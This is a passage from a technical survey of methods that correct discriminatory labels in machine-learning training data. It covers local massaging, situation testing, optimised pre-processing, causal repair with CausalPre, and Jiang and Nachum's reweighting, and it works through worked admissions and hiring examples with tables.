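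The case for assuming equal base rates is strongest when the features reflect discrimination. If women have fewer higher degrees because universities turned them away, comparing people with the same degree treats that earlier exclusion as a fair reason for rejecting them now. Assuming equal base rates also makes sense when there is more reason to doubt the labels than to think the groups differ, as with the researcher who diagnosed anxiety too readily around Eindhoven. Groups can have equal base rates and still differ in other ways. As Favier and colleagues note, if men liked football as much as women liked volleyball, both groups would have the same share of sports enthusiasts.

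Equal chances are easier to defend when a feature records something a decision-maker may reasonably reward. In the census income data, men work 42.4 hours a week on average and women 36.4, so men would earn more on average even if everyone had the same hourly wage. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) argues that if a model predicted the same average income for both sexes, men would receive less than women for the same hours, which it calls reverse discrimination.

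### Splitting a gap into explained and unexplained parts

Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore divide the demographic parity gap into two parts. One part comes from an *explanatory attribute*, a feature that is related to both the sensitive attribute and the label and that someone has declared a legitimate reason for different outcomes. They call the rest bad discrimination, and a correction should remove only this part.

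Their example is an imaginary university with two programs, medicine and computer science. A thousand women and a thousand men apply, and most of the women choose medicine, which is harder to get into.

| | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Accepted | 120 | 50 | 70 | 360 |
| Acceptance rate | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% |

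The university accepts 41 percent of the men and 19 percent of the women, a gap of 22 points. To find the explained part, Žliobaitė and colleagues first estimate the rate at which each program would have accepted everyone if it had ignored sex. They use the average of the men's and women's rates, which gives 20 percent for medicine and 40 percent for computer science. Then they calculate the gap that these rates would produce:

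explained gap = sum over programs of (share of men who chose it − share of women who chose it) × fair rate for the program

unexplained gap = whole gap − explained gap

Here the explained gap is (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.2 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12 points. The unexplained gap is 22 − 12 = 10 points.

The university's bias against women distorts each program's overall acceptance rate. The 17 percent rate for medicine is too low because most of its applicants were women, whom the university had marked down, and the 43 percent rate for computer science is too high because most of its applicants were men. Using these rates would increase the explained gap to 15.6 points and turn part of the bias against women into a bias against medicine, the program most of them choose.

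The simple average is right only if the bias helped men as much as it hurt women. Žliobaitė and colleagues assume this in their model of discrimination, in which a decision-maker scores each applicant fairly, then adds a fixed amount for men and subtracts the same amount for women. If the university had instead judged men correctly and only marked women down, the fair rates would be 25 and 45 percent, and the right correction would accept 100 more women without rejecting any more men. The explained gap would still be 12 points, so the size of the gap doesn't show whose labels are wrong.

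A small overall gap can also hide discrimination. If 80 percent of the women had applied to computer science and 80 percent of the men to medicine, with the same acceptance rates as in the table, the university would have accepted 31 percent of the women and 29 percent of the men. Women would seem to have a slight advantage, even though each program accepted them at a rate 10 percentage points lower than men's. Ordinary massaging would treat men as the disadvantaged group and increase the discrimination against women.

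Žliobaitė and colleagues cite the case of the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants to graduate study. An analysis by department found a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often than men to departments that were hard to enter. This analysis rules out bias against women only if the departments' different entry standards were legitimate.

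### How removing the whole gap can reverse the discrimination

To remove the imaginary university's whole gap while keeping its 600 acceptances, massaging would have to leave 300 women with positive labels. Even if women had the men's original acceptance rates in both programs, only 290 would be accepted, so a correction that reaches 300 has to favour women over men in at least one program.

*Local massaging*, the alternative that Žliobaitė and colleagues propose, also uses a ranker to choose borderline cases, but it works separately within each program and calculates the number of changes for each sex:

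labels to change = number of applicants of that sex × difference between their recorded rate and the fair rate

For medicine, this means accepting 800 × 0.05 = 40 more women and rejecting 200 × 0.05 = 10 of the accepted men. For computer science, it means accepting 10 more women and rejecting 40 of the accepted men. Local massaging changes 100 labels in total, while ordinary massaging would change 220. The table compares the resulting acceptance rates. Its figures for ordinary massaging are for an extreme case in which the ranker has no information about applicants except their program.

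| Correction | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 22 points |
| Ordinary massaging | 15% | 0% | 90% | 37.5% | 0 |
| Local massaging | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 12 points |

*Local preferential sampling* is meant to produce the same rates by applying preferential sampling within each program. As published, it removes and duplicates only half as many people as local massaging relabels, which would raise the rate for women in medicine to 17.5 percent. Reaching 20 percent takes the full number, 40 removals and 40 copies.

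Both methods change how many people each program accepts. Medicine goes from 170 acceptances to 200, which is impossible if it has only 170 places. Žliobaitė and colleagues think their rule suits loans or salary levels, where everyone who meets the standard can get a positive outcome. They say it may be more reasonable to keep the number of acceptances fixed for scholarships or university places.

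They tested the methods by training decision trees on the census income data and a Dutch census, treating a different attribute as explanatory each time. On the income data, ordinary massaging and preferential sampling reversed the discrimination when marital status was the explanatory attribute, and to a smaller extent when it was age or working hours. The local methods brought the unexplained gap close to zero in nearly every case. They worked less well on the Dutch data, where few attributes are strongly related to sex. Accuracy against the recorded labels fell by at most 5 percent.

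### Who decides which attributes are legitimate?

In the income data, the family relationship attribute explains much of the gap between men and women, but largely because its values "husband" and "wife" indicate a person's sex. The formula treats such an attribute the same way as working hours, and the more closely an attribute follows sex, the more discrimination it can make look justified. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore leave the choice of attribute to the law or to experts in the field, and say there is generally no objective truth about which attribute is the better explanation.

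Working hours are a harder case. Some women may work fewer hours because they prefer to, and others because their employer offered only part-time jobs or because they care for children without help. A bank predicting who can repay a loan may have good reason to consider income from those hours, whatever caused them. An employer deciding whom to promote has a weaker case for considering hours that its own managers assigned. Whether an attribute is legitimate can therefore vary between decision-makers, depending on who caused the difference and what the label is meant to measure.

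The split into explained and unexplained parts also assumes that past decision-makers discriminated only by looking at a person's sex. If the university had set a higher standard for medicine because women preferred it, that would be discrimination too, but the formula would count the resulting gap as explained. A developer can recalculate the unexplained gap with different explanatory attributes to see how much it changes, but that won't show which attributes are the right ones to use.

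With enough attributes, hardly any two people match exactly, and if everyone is unique, there is nobody to compare them with and no discrimination can be found. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore use a clustering algorithm to sort people into between 5 and 16 groups with similar features, leaving out attributes very closely related to sex, such as marital status and occupation. They then apply the local methods within each group. In their test, this removed the unexplained gap, while the ordinary methods again removed too much.

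### Comparing each person with similar people

Luong, Ruggieri and Turini compare individuals instead of programs or clusters. They adapted *situation testing*, an established way to gather evidence of discrimination by comparing pairs of people who are alike except for the sensitive attribute. For each rejected woman in a hiring file, their method finds a fixed number of the women most similar to her and the same number of the most similar men. If the employer rejected a much larger share of these women than of these men, the method classifies her rejection as discriminatory and changes her label to "accepted".

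Suppose the employer rejected a woman, and also rejected four of the five women most like her but only one of the five men most like her. The difference is 60 percentage points, so with a threshold of 20 points her label would change to acceptance. The comparison gives a reason for changing this particular woman's label, which massaging doesn't. This method also leaves the men's labels unchanged, so total acceptances rise.

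The result depends heavily on how the developer measures similarity. For example, massaging changes the label of applicant 7 in Kamiran and Calders's table, the native woman with a high-school education who applied for a job in education. If similarity depends only on ethnicity and degree, the two women most like her are applicants 8 and 10, and the two men most like her are applicants 1 and 3. The employer accepted all four, so this comparison finds no discrimination and leaves her label negative.

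If job type counts for more than the other two features together, the most similar women are applicants 6 and 9, who also applied in education and whom the employer rejected. The most similar men are still applicants 1 and 3, because no man applied in education. The difference is now 100 points and her label changes, but the evidence comes from men who wanted a different kind of job. A developer can guard against this by also setting a limit on how different the neighbours may be, and leaving a label unchanged when too few people fall within that limit.

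*From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes the need to define similarity as a general drawback of such methods. It reports that Lenders and Calders developed an algorithm that learns each feature's weight from the data. The developer then doesn't have to choose the weights by hand, but someone still has to decide which features the algorithm may use.

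Discrimination may also have affected the features that make two people look similar. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, first estimate how a person's other features would have differed if they had belonged to the other group. Suppose a woman has four years' experience and a causal model implies that she would have had six if she had been a man. Their method compares the outcomes of women with about four years' experience and men with about six. In two test scenarios, it found more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing. It is designed to detect discrimination in decisions, but a developer could use its findings to choose which labels to correct. It requires a causal model of how sex affects experience, which may be harder to defend than a measure of similarity.

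### Limiting the change to any one record

Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, treat the correction as an optimisation problem. They look for a set of probabilities that says, for each kind of person, how likely the correction is to change the person's features or label, and to what. A young man with a positive label might keep his record with probability 0.8 and have his label changed with probability 0.2. The problem has one objective and two constraints:

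minimise: the difference between the distribution of the new data and that of the recorded data

so that, for every group and outcome: |share of the group with the outcome / target share − 1| ≤ ε

and, for every kind of person: expected cost of the changes to the record ≤ c

The objective keeps the data useful for training. The constraint with ε limits the gap in outcomes between groups, and a smaller ε allows a smaller gap. The developer sets a penalty for each change, and c limits the average penalty for people who start with the same record. If moving someone into the next age category has a penalty of 1 and c is 0.25, the correction can make that change with probability at most 0.25. A very high penalty rules a change out almost entirely.

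Without the limit on individual changes, the developer could solve the problem by replacing every record with one drawn at random from the whole population. This would remove the gap and preserve the overall distribution, but each new record would be unrelated to the person it described.

Calmon and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 American criminal records, where the label shows whether a person reoffended. They heavily penalized changing a label from "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", or moving anyone by more than one category of age or number of past crimes. They required the rates of any two groups to be within about 10 percent of each other, rather than setting a target share.

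| Group | Reoffending rate before | Reoffending rate after |
|---|---|---|
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |

The men's rates fell to 10 percent above the rate for white women, which was the lowest. The correction therefore mostly affected African-American men, many of whose labels changed from "reoffended" to "did not reoffend". Whether this made the data more accurate depends on whether the original records exaggerated these men's reoffending, a question Calmon and colleagues set aside.

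The constraint covers every combination of race and sex, so it avoids the problem with massaging, where closing the gap between men and women widened the gap between ethnic groups. Calmon and colleagues also describe a version that compares only people who share a chosen attribute, such as education level, which would allow differences explained by that attribute to remain. They did not test this version, and they warn that the resulting groups must be large enough for reliable statistics.

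The two constraints can conflict. With c at 0.25, no solution existed when ε was about 0.2 or lower, so the developer had to accept either larger changes to individual records or a larger gap. A developer who sets a target share can use the overall rate in the recorded data, but Calmon and colleagues caution that this may perpetuate existing bias and that how to choose a fairer target is largely an open question.

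Because the method changes features as well as labels, it has to transform each new applicant's features before the classifier uses them. Unlike relabelling, this requires the applicant's sensitive attribute.

### Cutting causal paths

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each attribute to the attributes it directly affects. A graph of hiring for manual labour might have arrows from sex to physical strength, from strength to hiring, and from sex directly to hiring. If strength matters for the job, a correction should remove the direct effect of sex on hiring and keep the effect that passes through strength.

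*CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) automates this kind of repair. The developer first specifies which attributes are *admissible* and which are *inadmissible*. Admissible attributes may influence the decision even if the sensitive attribute affects them, while inadmissible ones carry sensitive information and should have no direct influence. CausalPre then removes the arrows that lead directly to the label from sensitive or inadmissible attributes, so that every route from the sensitive attribute to the label passes through an admissible attribute. If marital status is inadmissible and working hours are admissible, marital status can affect income only by changing a person's hours.

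The method leaves the relationships among the attributes as they are and changes only how the label depends on them:

new distribution = recorded distribution of the attributes × chance of each label given the permitted attributes

The permitted attributes are the admissible ones and any that are unrelated to the sensitive attribute. CausalPre then draws a new dataset from this distribution instead of marking particular women's labels as wrong. In the new data, a woman has the same chance of a positive label as a man with the same permitted attributes. Twenty attributes with ten values each have 10²⁰ possible combinations, too many to estimate directly, so CausalPre uses small, overlapping sets of closely related attributes.

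Earlier methods of causal repair often needed the whole causal graph, which is seldom known. CausalPre needs only the developer's classification of the attributes. It assumes that the statistical relationships in the data match those of the true causal graph, and that the classifier closely reproduces the patterns in its training data. It also assumes that the sensitive attribute has no effect on the attributes that the developer has treated as unrelated to it.

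CausalPre also estimates the chance of a positive label from the recorded labels of men and women together. If the program is the only permitted attribute in the admissions example, every applicant to medicine gets a 17 percent chance of acceptance and every applicant to computer science gets 43 percent. The remaining gap between men and women is 15.6 points, compared with the 12 points that Žliobaitė and colleagues consider explained. This removes the direct effect of sex, but the programs' acceptance rates still reflect some of its past influence.

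Zheng and colleagues tested CausalPre on the census income data, criminal reoffending data and a larger census dataset of 196,130 people. They measured discrimination by comparing the odds of a positive prediction for people who had the same admissible attributes but belonged to different groups. On the larger census dataset, CausalPre reduced discrimination by 77 percent for logistic regression, 69 percent for random forests and 59 percent for a neural network. AUC against the recorded labels fell by less than 0.7 percent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that more powerful models kept more of the discrimination because they pick up finer correlations in the data.

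A method counted as successful if it left less discrimination than the original data and predicted better than a classifier trained without the sensitive and inadmissible attributes. Only CausalPre succeeded consistently across the datasets and classifiers, and some of the other methods ran out of memory or time on the larger datasets. On the reoffending data, another method, OTClean, did about as well, though CausalPre removed more discrimination.

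A variant called CausalPre+ mixes the repaired distribution with the original one to preserve more accuracy. This worked on the reoffending data, but on the two census datasets, where the sensitive attributes are more strongly linked to the label, mixing in even 1 percent of the original distribution could leave some discrimination.

Zheng and colleagues also generated 50,000 records from a known causal graph and checked which arrows remained after each repair. CausalPre removed the forbidden arrows and kept all the permitted ones, while the other methods often deleted legitimate arrows or created false ones. This is good evidence that CausalPre carries out the developer's instructions, but those instructions could still be wrong. If a developer declares working hours admissible, but managers gave women fewer hours because of their sex, CausalPre will preserve the effect of that discrimination,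 and a measure that compares only people with the same hours won't detect it.

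## What must be true for reweighting to reproduce fair labels?

A developer who has decided what a fair world would look like also needs to know how bias turned that world's labels into the recorded ones. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) describe a particular kind of biased labeller and prove that reweighting the records can undo its bias without changing any of them. Some assumption about how the labels became biased is unavoidable because, as they point out in the version published in 2020, it is impossible to learn the fair labels from biased labels alone.

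### A labeller who stays close to the fair labels

Jiang and Nachum imagine a labeller who tries to be accurate but is biased, perhaps unconsciously, against certain groups. People with the same features have a fair probability f of getting a positive label from an unbiased process, and a recorded probability r of getting one from the biased labeller. They assume the labeller produces a fixed amount of bias and otherwise keeps r as close to f as possible.

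Closeness here means a small *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a label with two values, it is:

KL(r, f) = r × ln(r / f) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − r) / (1 − f))

The divergence is zero when r equals f, and it grows fastest when f is near 0 or 1. Lowering a chance by 10 percentage points gives a divergence of 0.020 if it starts at 50 percent and 0.070 if it starts at 95 percent. A labeller who keeps the divergence small will therefore discriminate mainly in borderline cases, where Kamiran and Calders also expected to find prejudice.

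The measure of bias depends on the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, with women as the disadvantaged group, bias is the women's average recorded chance minus the average for all applicants. This equals the average of c × r over all applicants, where r is an applicant's recorded chance and c is (1 / share of women) − 1 for a woman and −1 for a man. If half the applicants are women, c is 1 for women and −1 for men.

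The labeller's problem is to minimise the average divergence while holding the average of c × r at a fixed value. The usual way to solve such a problem is to add a multiple of the constraint, with an unknown coefficient λ:

minimise the average of: KL(r, f) + λ × c × r

Because r can take a different value for each kind of person, the derivative with respect to r has to be zero for each of them:

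ln(r / (1 − r)) − ln(f / (1 − f)) + λ × c = 0

Rearranging and taking exponentials gives the relation between biased and fair labels:

recorded odds = fair odds × exp(−λ × c)

Odds are the chance of a positive label divided by the chance of a negative one. Since c is the same for all women, the labeller multiplies every woman's odds by one constant and every man's by another. If half the applicants are women and λ is 0.69, women's odds halve and men's odds double. With several groups or criteria, each has its own λ and c, and the exponent contains the sum of the products λc.

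### From odds to weights

Turning the relation round gives the correction:

fair odds = recorded odds × exp(λ × c)

A developer can't apply this formula directly because a dataset contains only labels, not the probabilities behind them. Jiang and Nachum apply it through weights instead. For each person, the weights for a positive and a negative label are in the ratio exp(λ × c) to 1 and add up to 1.

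Suppose 100 women with the same features have a 0.4 recorded chance of a positive label, and the ratio of positive to negative weights is 2 to 1. The 40 positive labels each get a weight of 2/3, for a total of 26.7, and the 60 negative labels each get 1/3, for a total of 20. Positive labels now make up 26.7 / 46.7 = 0.57 of the weight. Doubling the odds from 0.67 to 1.33 gives the same answer. If a learner doesn't accept weights, the developer can keep each case with a probability equal to its weight and drop the rest.

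The paper's main theorem generalises this calculation. For any measure of a classifier's errors, or loss:

average of (weight × loss on recorded labels) = constant × average loss on fair labels, over a shifted population

Training on the weighted records is therefore equivalent to training on the fair labels, but for a different mix of people. In the example, the 100 women have a total weight of 46.7. Another 100 women with a recorded chance of 0.8 would have a total weight of 80 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3 = 60, so they would influence the classifier more. This does no harm if the classifier is flexible enough to fit both groups separately. A simpler model cannot, and the weights shift its fit towards the women with better records.

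Jiang and Nachum also prove that a flexible classifier gets closer to the fair chances as the data grows, if the developer has the right λ and people with similar features have similar chances. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added, because with n cases and D features, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)). Halving the bound takes 256 times as much data with two features and about 17 million times as much with ten, though less if the features are closely related.

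### Finding the coefficients by retraining

Nobody tells the developer what λ is. Jiang and Nachum find it by assuming that the fair labels satisfy the chosen criterion and adjusting the weights until the classifier satisfies it too. For demographic parity, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. For each group, calculate its rate of positive predictions minus the overall rate.
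3. Multiply this difference by a fixed step size and subtract the result from the group's coefficient, which starts at zero.
4. Give each positive case in the group a weight of exp(coefficient) / (1 + exp(coefficient)), and each negative case a weight of 1 / (1 + exp(coefficient)).
5. Retrain with the new weights and go back to step 2.

If the women's rate is 20 percentage points below the overall rate in the first round and the step size is 1, their coefficient rises to 0.2. Their positive cases then get a weight of 0.55 and their negative cases 0.45. Jiang and Nachum used this step size and 100 rounds in all their experiments on fairness datasets.

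The choice of groups to adjust also matters. If the developer lists both women and men, the two coefficients stay in the proportion the theory requires. If the developer lists only women, men's positive and negative cases keep equal weights, which amounts to assuming men's recorded labels are already fair.

Equal opportunity is harder because it concerns people whose fair label is positive, and the developer doesn't know who they are. Jiang and Nachum use the recorded labels as a substitute, despite the errors in them. They cover *equalized odds* too, which also requires that people with a negative label be wrongly predicted positive at the same rate in each group. This takes a second coefficient for each group to set the weights of its negative cases.

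### Results from 2019

Jiang and Nachum tested the algorithm on five datasets, predicting who would buy a bank product (45,211 people in five age groups), who would reoffend (7,918 people, grouped by race and sex), which communities had high crime (1,994 communities, grouped by racial composition), who was a bad credit risk (1,000 people, under or over 30) and who earned more than $50,000 (48,842 people, grouped by race and sex).

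They compared it with an ordinary logistic regression, with separate cut-offs for each group, and with a Lagrangian method, which penalises unfair predictions during training. In the table, the first number is the percentage of test cases where the prediction differs from the recorded label, and the second is the remaining violation of demographic parity in percentage points.

| Dataset | No correction | Separate cut-offs | Lagrangian | Jiang and Nachum |
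|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4 / 3.5 | 9.7 / 0.7 | 10.5 / 1.3 | 9.6 / 0.6 |
| Reoffending | 31.5 / 20.5 | 32.5 / 2.0 | 40.2 / 5.0 | 35.4 / 1.6 |
| Communities | 11.6 / 42.1 | 32.1 / 6.5 | 28.5 / 5.2 | 30.1 / 1.1 |
| German credit | 24.9 / 7.7 | 24.9 / 3.5 | 25.5 / 4.1 | 25.2 / 1.4 |
| Census income | 14.2 / 11.7 | 16.6 / 1.3 | 20.5 / 2.0 | 16.5 / 0.4 |

The algorithm had the smallest violation on all five datasets. Jiang and Nachum repeated the comparison for equal opportunity, equalized odds and a version of demographic parity in which the classifier isn't given the group. Across all four criteria, the algorithm had the smallest violation in 15 of 20 cases.

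The communities result is less impressive than it looks. The weighted classifier had an error of 30 percent. A "high" crime rate meant one above the 70th percentile, so a classifier that never predicted high crime would have about the same error, and it would have no gap.

Jiang and Nachum measured these errors against the recorded labels, so the errors don't show whether the weights restored the fair labels. On the census data, they also increased the coefficients gradually from zero. Error was lowest with no correction and the fairness violation was smallest with full correction, but this would happen whether or not the corrected labels were fair.

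Their one test against known correct labels used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They relabelled a random fifth of the training images as the digit 2 and adjusted the weights until the classifier predicted 2 about 10 percent of the time, the true rate. On correctly labelled test images, a network trained on the altered labels was 88.2 percent accurate, compared with 97.9 percent for one trained on the original labels. The Lagrangian method reached 94.1 percent, and weighting reached 96.2 percent in the 2019 paper and 97.0 percent in the 2020 version.

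This relabelling broke the method's own assumption that a biased labeller only multiplies the odds of each label. Such a labeller could never turn an unmistakable 7 into a 2, because the image's fair probability of being a 2 is zero. The method probably succeeded because digits are easy to tell apart. A clear 7 still had the label 7 four times out of five, so the correction only had to keep the right label the most likely one. That is harder in hiring, where recruiters more often face applicants whom even an unbiased panel might accept or reject.

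### If fair rates differ between groups

The algorithm stops adjusting when the classifier satisfies the criterion, so it works only if the fair labels also satisfy that criterion. Suppose managers accept 40 percent of women and 57 percent of men, and the algorithm doubles the women's odds to close the gap. The correction is right if an unbiased panel would also have accepted 57 percent of women. But if the panel would have accepted 40 percent, the recorded labels were already fair and the correction made them wrong. The developer would see the same data and result in both cases.

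Ionescu and colleagues discuss this uncertainty about reweighing using the real example of postpartum depression. If the condition really is more common in a minority group, reweighing makes a model miss more of the group's patients. If doctors instead screen the group less often and record too few of its cases, reweighing may correct some of the bias.

Their simulations covered only the first possibility. When the group with more cases was a minority, reweighing narrowed the gap in missed cases for logistic regression, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from missing more of the minority's cases and only a quarter from missing fewer of the majority's. A decision tree had almost no gap before reweighing, which created one of 4.3 points.

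### If bias flips labels at random

The other condition is that the labeller multiplies odds. The random flips that Favier and colleagues use to model label bias don't do this. Let u be the chance that someone in a group with a positive fair label gets a negative recorded one, and v the chance of the opposite error. A recorded positive is either a fair positive that survived or a fair negative that flipped, so:

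recorded chance = (1 − u) × fair chance + v × (1 − fair chance) = v + (1 − u − v) × fair chance

The recorded chance is a straight-line function of the fair chance. This makes a large difference for the strongest applicants. If managers reject half of all deserving women however good they are, a woman with a fair chance of 99 percent has a recorded chance of 49.5 percent. A labeller who instead halves her odds lowers her chance only to 98 percent.

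A developer who knows the flip rates can reverse the calculation:

fair chance = (recorded chance − v) / (1 − u − v)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) derives both formulas for the more general case where u and v vary with a person's features. If u and v add up to 1, the recorded chance is v for everybody, so the fair labels cannot be inferred from it.

### What reweighing assumes

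Selection bias does change the odds by a constant. Consider people in one group who have the same features. Suppose a share s of those with positive labels and a share t of those with negative labels end up in the file. Then:

recorded odds = (fair chance × s) / ((1 − fair chance) × t) = fair odds × (s / t)

For demographic parity, this has the same form as Jiang and Nachum's relation, although they were modelling biased labels and not missing records.

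Reweighing also multiplies odds by a constant, which is equivalent to the fixed shift in log-odds that Ionescu and colleagues derived:

corrected odds = recorded odds × (overall odds / group's odds)

Reweighing exactly undoes selection bias if the groups had equal base rates before selection and the overall share of positive labels in the dataset is correct. Favier and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses reweighing implicitly assumes this kind of selection bias, even though Kamiran and Calders proposed it for records of discriminatory decisions.

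### Both biases in one example

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and half of each group has relevant experience. An unbiased panel would accept 80 percent of the experienced applicants and 20 percent of the others, so the fair base rate is 50 percent for both sexes.

In a file with label bias, managers rejected half of the women the panel would have accepted and accepted half of the men the panel would have rejected. In a file with selection bias, all the labels are right, but two-thirds of the accepted women and two-thirds of the rejected men are missing. Either way, 25 percent of the women and 75 percent of the men in the file have a positive label. Reweighing therefore makes the same correction to both files, tripling women's odds of a positive label and dividing men's by three.

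The tables show the chances a classifier would learn if it could fit each kind of applicant exactly. For the last column, Jiang and Nachum's algorithm reweights the examples for both sexes until the two sexes have equal average chances in the file.

| Label bias | Fair | Recorded | After reweighing | After Jiang and Nachum's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced women | 80% | 40% | 67% | 71% |
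| Inexperienced women | 20% | 10% | 25% | 29% |
| Experienced men | 80% | 90% | 75% | 71% |
| Inexperienced men | 20% | 60% | 33% | 29% |

| Selection bias | Fair | Recorded | After reweighing | After Jiang and Nachum's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced women | 80% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Inexperienced women | 20% | 8% | 20% | 30% |
| Experienced men | 80% | 92% | 80% | 70% |
| Inexperienced men | 20% | 43% | 20% | 13% |

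Reweighing restores every fair chance in the file with selection bias but none in the file with label bias. Multiplying all women's odds by a different constant would not have corrected the label bias, because experienced women need their odds multiplied by 6 and inexperienced women by 2.25. The straight-line formula does restore the fair chances in that file. It doubles women's recorded chances, and for men it subtracts 50 percentage points and doubles the result.

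In the file with label bias, the weighted gap between women and men is zero even though all four chances are wrong. The weights make the 500 experienced women count as 600 and the 500 inexperienced women as 400, which raises the women's average to 50 percent. Among the real applicants, half of whom are experienced, the corrected chances average 46 percent for women and 54 percent for men, leaving an 8-point gap.

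Jiang and Nachum's algorithm avoids this problem because it measures the gap without weights. When the labels are biased, it gives men and women with the same experience the same probability. These probabilities are still wrong, but they fall on the right side of 50 percent, so a classifier that accepts everyone above 50 percent would make the best decisions.

With selection bias, the algorithm overcorrects in favour of women. Most of the missing women were experienced, so only 35 percent of the women left in the data have experience, compared with 65 percent of the men. Fair chances would average 41 percent for these women and 59 percent for these men, but the algorithm treats that gap as bias and removes it. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if two groups had equal base rates and selection then worked against only one, a perfectly fair model will normally show a gap on the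 remaining data, and forcing the gap to zero moves the model away from the fair labels.

Reweighing has trouble too when the missing records change the overall share of positive labels. If the file is missing two-thirds of the accepted women but no men, only 40 percent of its labels are positive. Reweighing then gives both sexes the same chance of a positive label, 73 percent with experience and 14 percent without, but these chances are too low. Reweighing also did worse than the theory predicts in Favier and colleagues' simulations of selection bias, perhaps because the simulations used random forests, which may respond less to weights.

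### How the methods cope with flipped labels

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, changed up to 90 percent of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. In other tests, they removed up to 90 percent of the group's positive or negative cases. They tested the classifiers on unaltered data. Errors and unfairness changed relatively little for reweighing and for Jiang and Nachum's method, even though flipped labels break the assumptions behind both. Several other fairness methods became much worse. However, an ordinary logistic regression was also fairly stable, so stability is weak evidence that a method has recovered the fair labels.

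Sharma and colleagues also prove a bound for reweighing when one combination of group and label is under-represented. Let α be the share of the rarest combination in the original data divided by the share of the most common one. Then, for any classifier:

(α² / 4) × original loss ≤ reweighed loss on the biased data ≤ (4 / α) × original loss

The bound holds no matter how many cases are missing, but it doesn't cover flipped labels, and it is very loose. In the census income data, α is about 0.08, so the reweighed loss could be anywhere from 0.0016 to 50 times the original loss.

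In *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared Jiang and Nachum's method with their own. Their method trains a separate model on each group and discards cases whose labels are probably wrong according to either model. They used four datasets and flipped 20 or 40 percent of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, alone or together with the same percentage of the favoured group's negative labels. Their method had a lower test error in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Each method had the smaller equal-opportunity gap in six comparisons, and they tied in the other four.

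The same experiments included *group peer loss*, a training method from *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) designed for labels that flip at different rates in different groups. It makes the right assumption about this kind of bias, but it had higher error than Jiang and Nachum's method in 15 of the 16 comparisons. On these datasets, modeling the bias correctly mattered less for accuracy than other differences between the methods.

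## When does training on corrected data give the most accurate classifier?

A classifier that only accepts or rejects people makes the best decision about an applicant if it correctly places her chance of a positive fair label above or below 50 percent, even if its estimate of that chance is inexact. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows when a developer can use biased records to learn the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which makes the fewest errors on fair labels that the available features allow. *Recovery* means learning that classifier from the biased data.

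### Blum and Stangl's model

The model has an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, each with its own best rule for predicting fair labels. Both rules accept the same share of their group and have the same error rate, η, which is below one half and doesn't depend on a person's features. These errors, or noise, reflect everything about people's suitability that the features don't show. Together, these assumptions give the groups equal base rates.

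The advantaged group's records are correct. In the disadvantaged group, some people are missing from the data, at a rate that depends on their fair label, and some of the remaining positive labels have flipped to negative. No negative labels become positive. Both the omissions and the flips are random among people with the same fair label.

The best rule may differ between the groups. If one rule were best for both, a developer could learn it from the advantaged group's records and ignore the other group's biased records.

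### Right decisions from wrong probabilities

As in the earlier example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and half of them have relevant experience. An unbiased panel would accept 80 percent of the experienced applicants and 20 percent of the others, so η is 0.2 and the best classifier accepts everyone with experience. This time, managers judge the men correctly but reject half of the women the panel would accept.

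| | Panel accepts | Managers accept | Managers reject | Fair odds | Recorded odds | Odds after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced women | 400 | 200 | 300 | 4 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Inexperienced women | 100 | 50 | 450 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Experienced men | 400 | 400 | 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Inexperienced men | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Only 40 percent of the experienced women have a positive recorded label, so ordinary training produces a classifier that rejects every woman. Rejecting every woman makes 250 errors on the women's recorded labels, and accepting the experienced women would make 350. On the fair labels, rejecting every woman makes 500 errors and accepting the experienced ones makes 200.

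Blum and Stangl's reweighting gives accepted women a larger weight, chosen so that women's overall odds match men's:

weight = men's recorded odds / women's recorded odds = (500/500) / (250/750) = 3

The weight triples the odds for all women, to 2 for those with experience and 1/3 for those without. A classifier trained on the weighted data therefore accepts the experienced women and rejects the others, as the best classifier does. But it would give experienced women a 67 percent chance instead of the correct 80, and inexperienced women 25 percent instead of 20.

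This explains how Blum and Stangl can prove that reweighting recovers from flipped labels, although Favier and colleagues conclude that reweighing doesn't undo label bias. Favier and colleagues consider probabilities, which no single weight can correct here, but any weight between 1.5 and 9 is good enough for the decisions.

An unweighted classifier could achieve the same effect with a separate cut-off for women, such as accepting every woman whose recorded chance was above 25 percent. Favier and colleagues point out that correcting the scores within each group always amounts to choosing a cut-off for that group, and that biased data alone can't show which cut-off is right.

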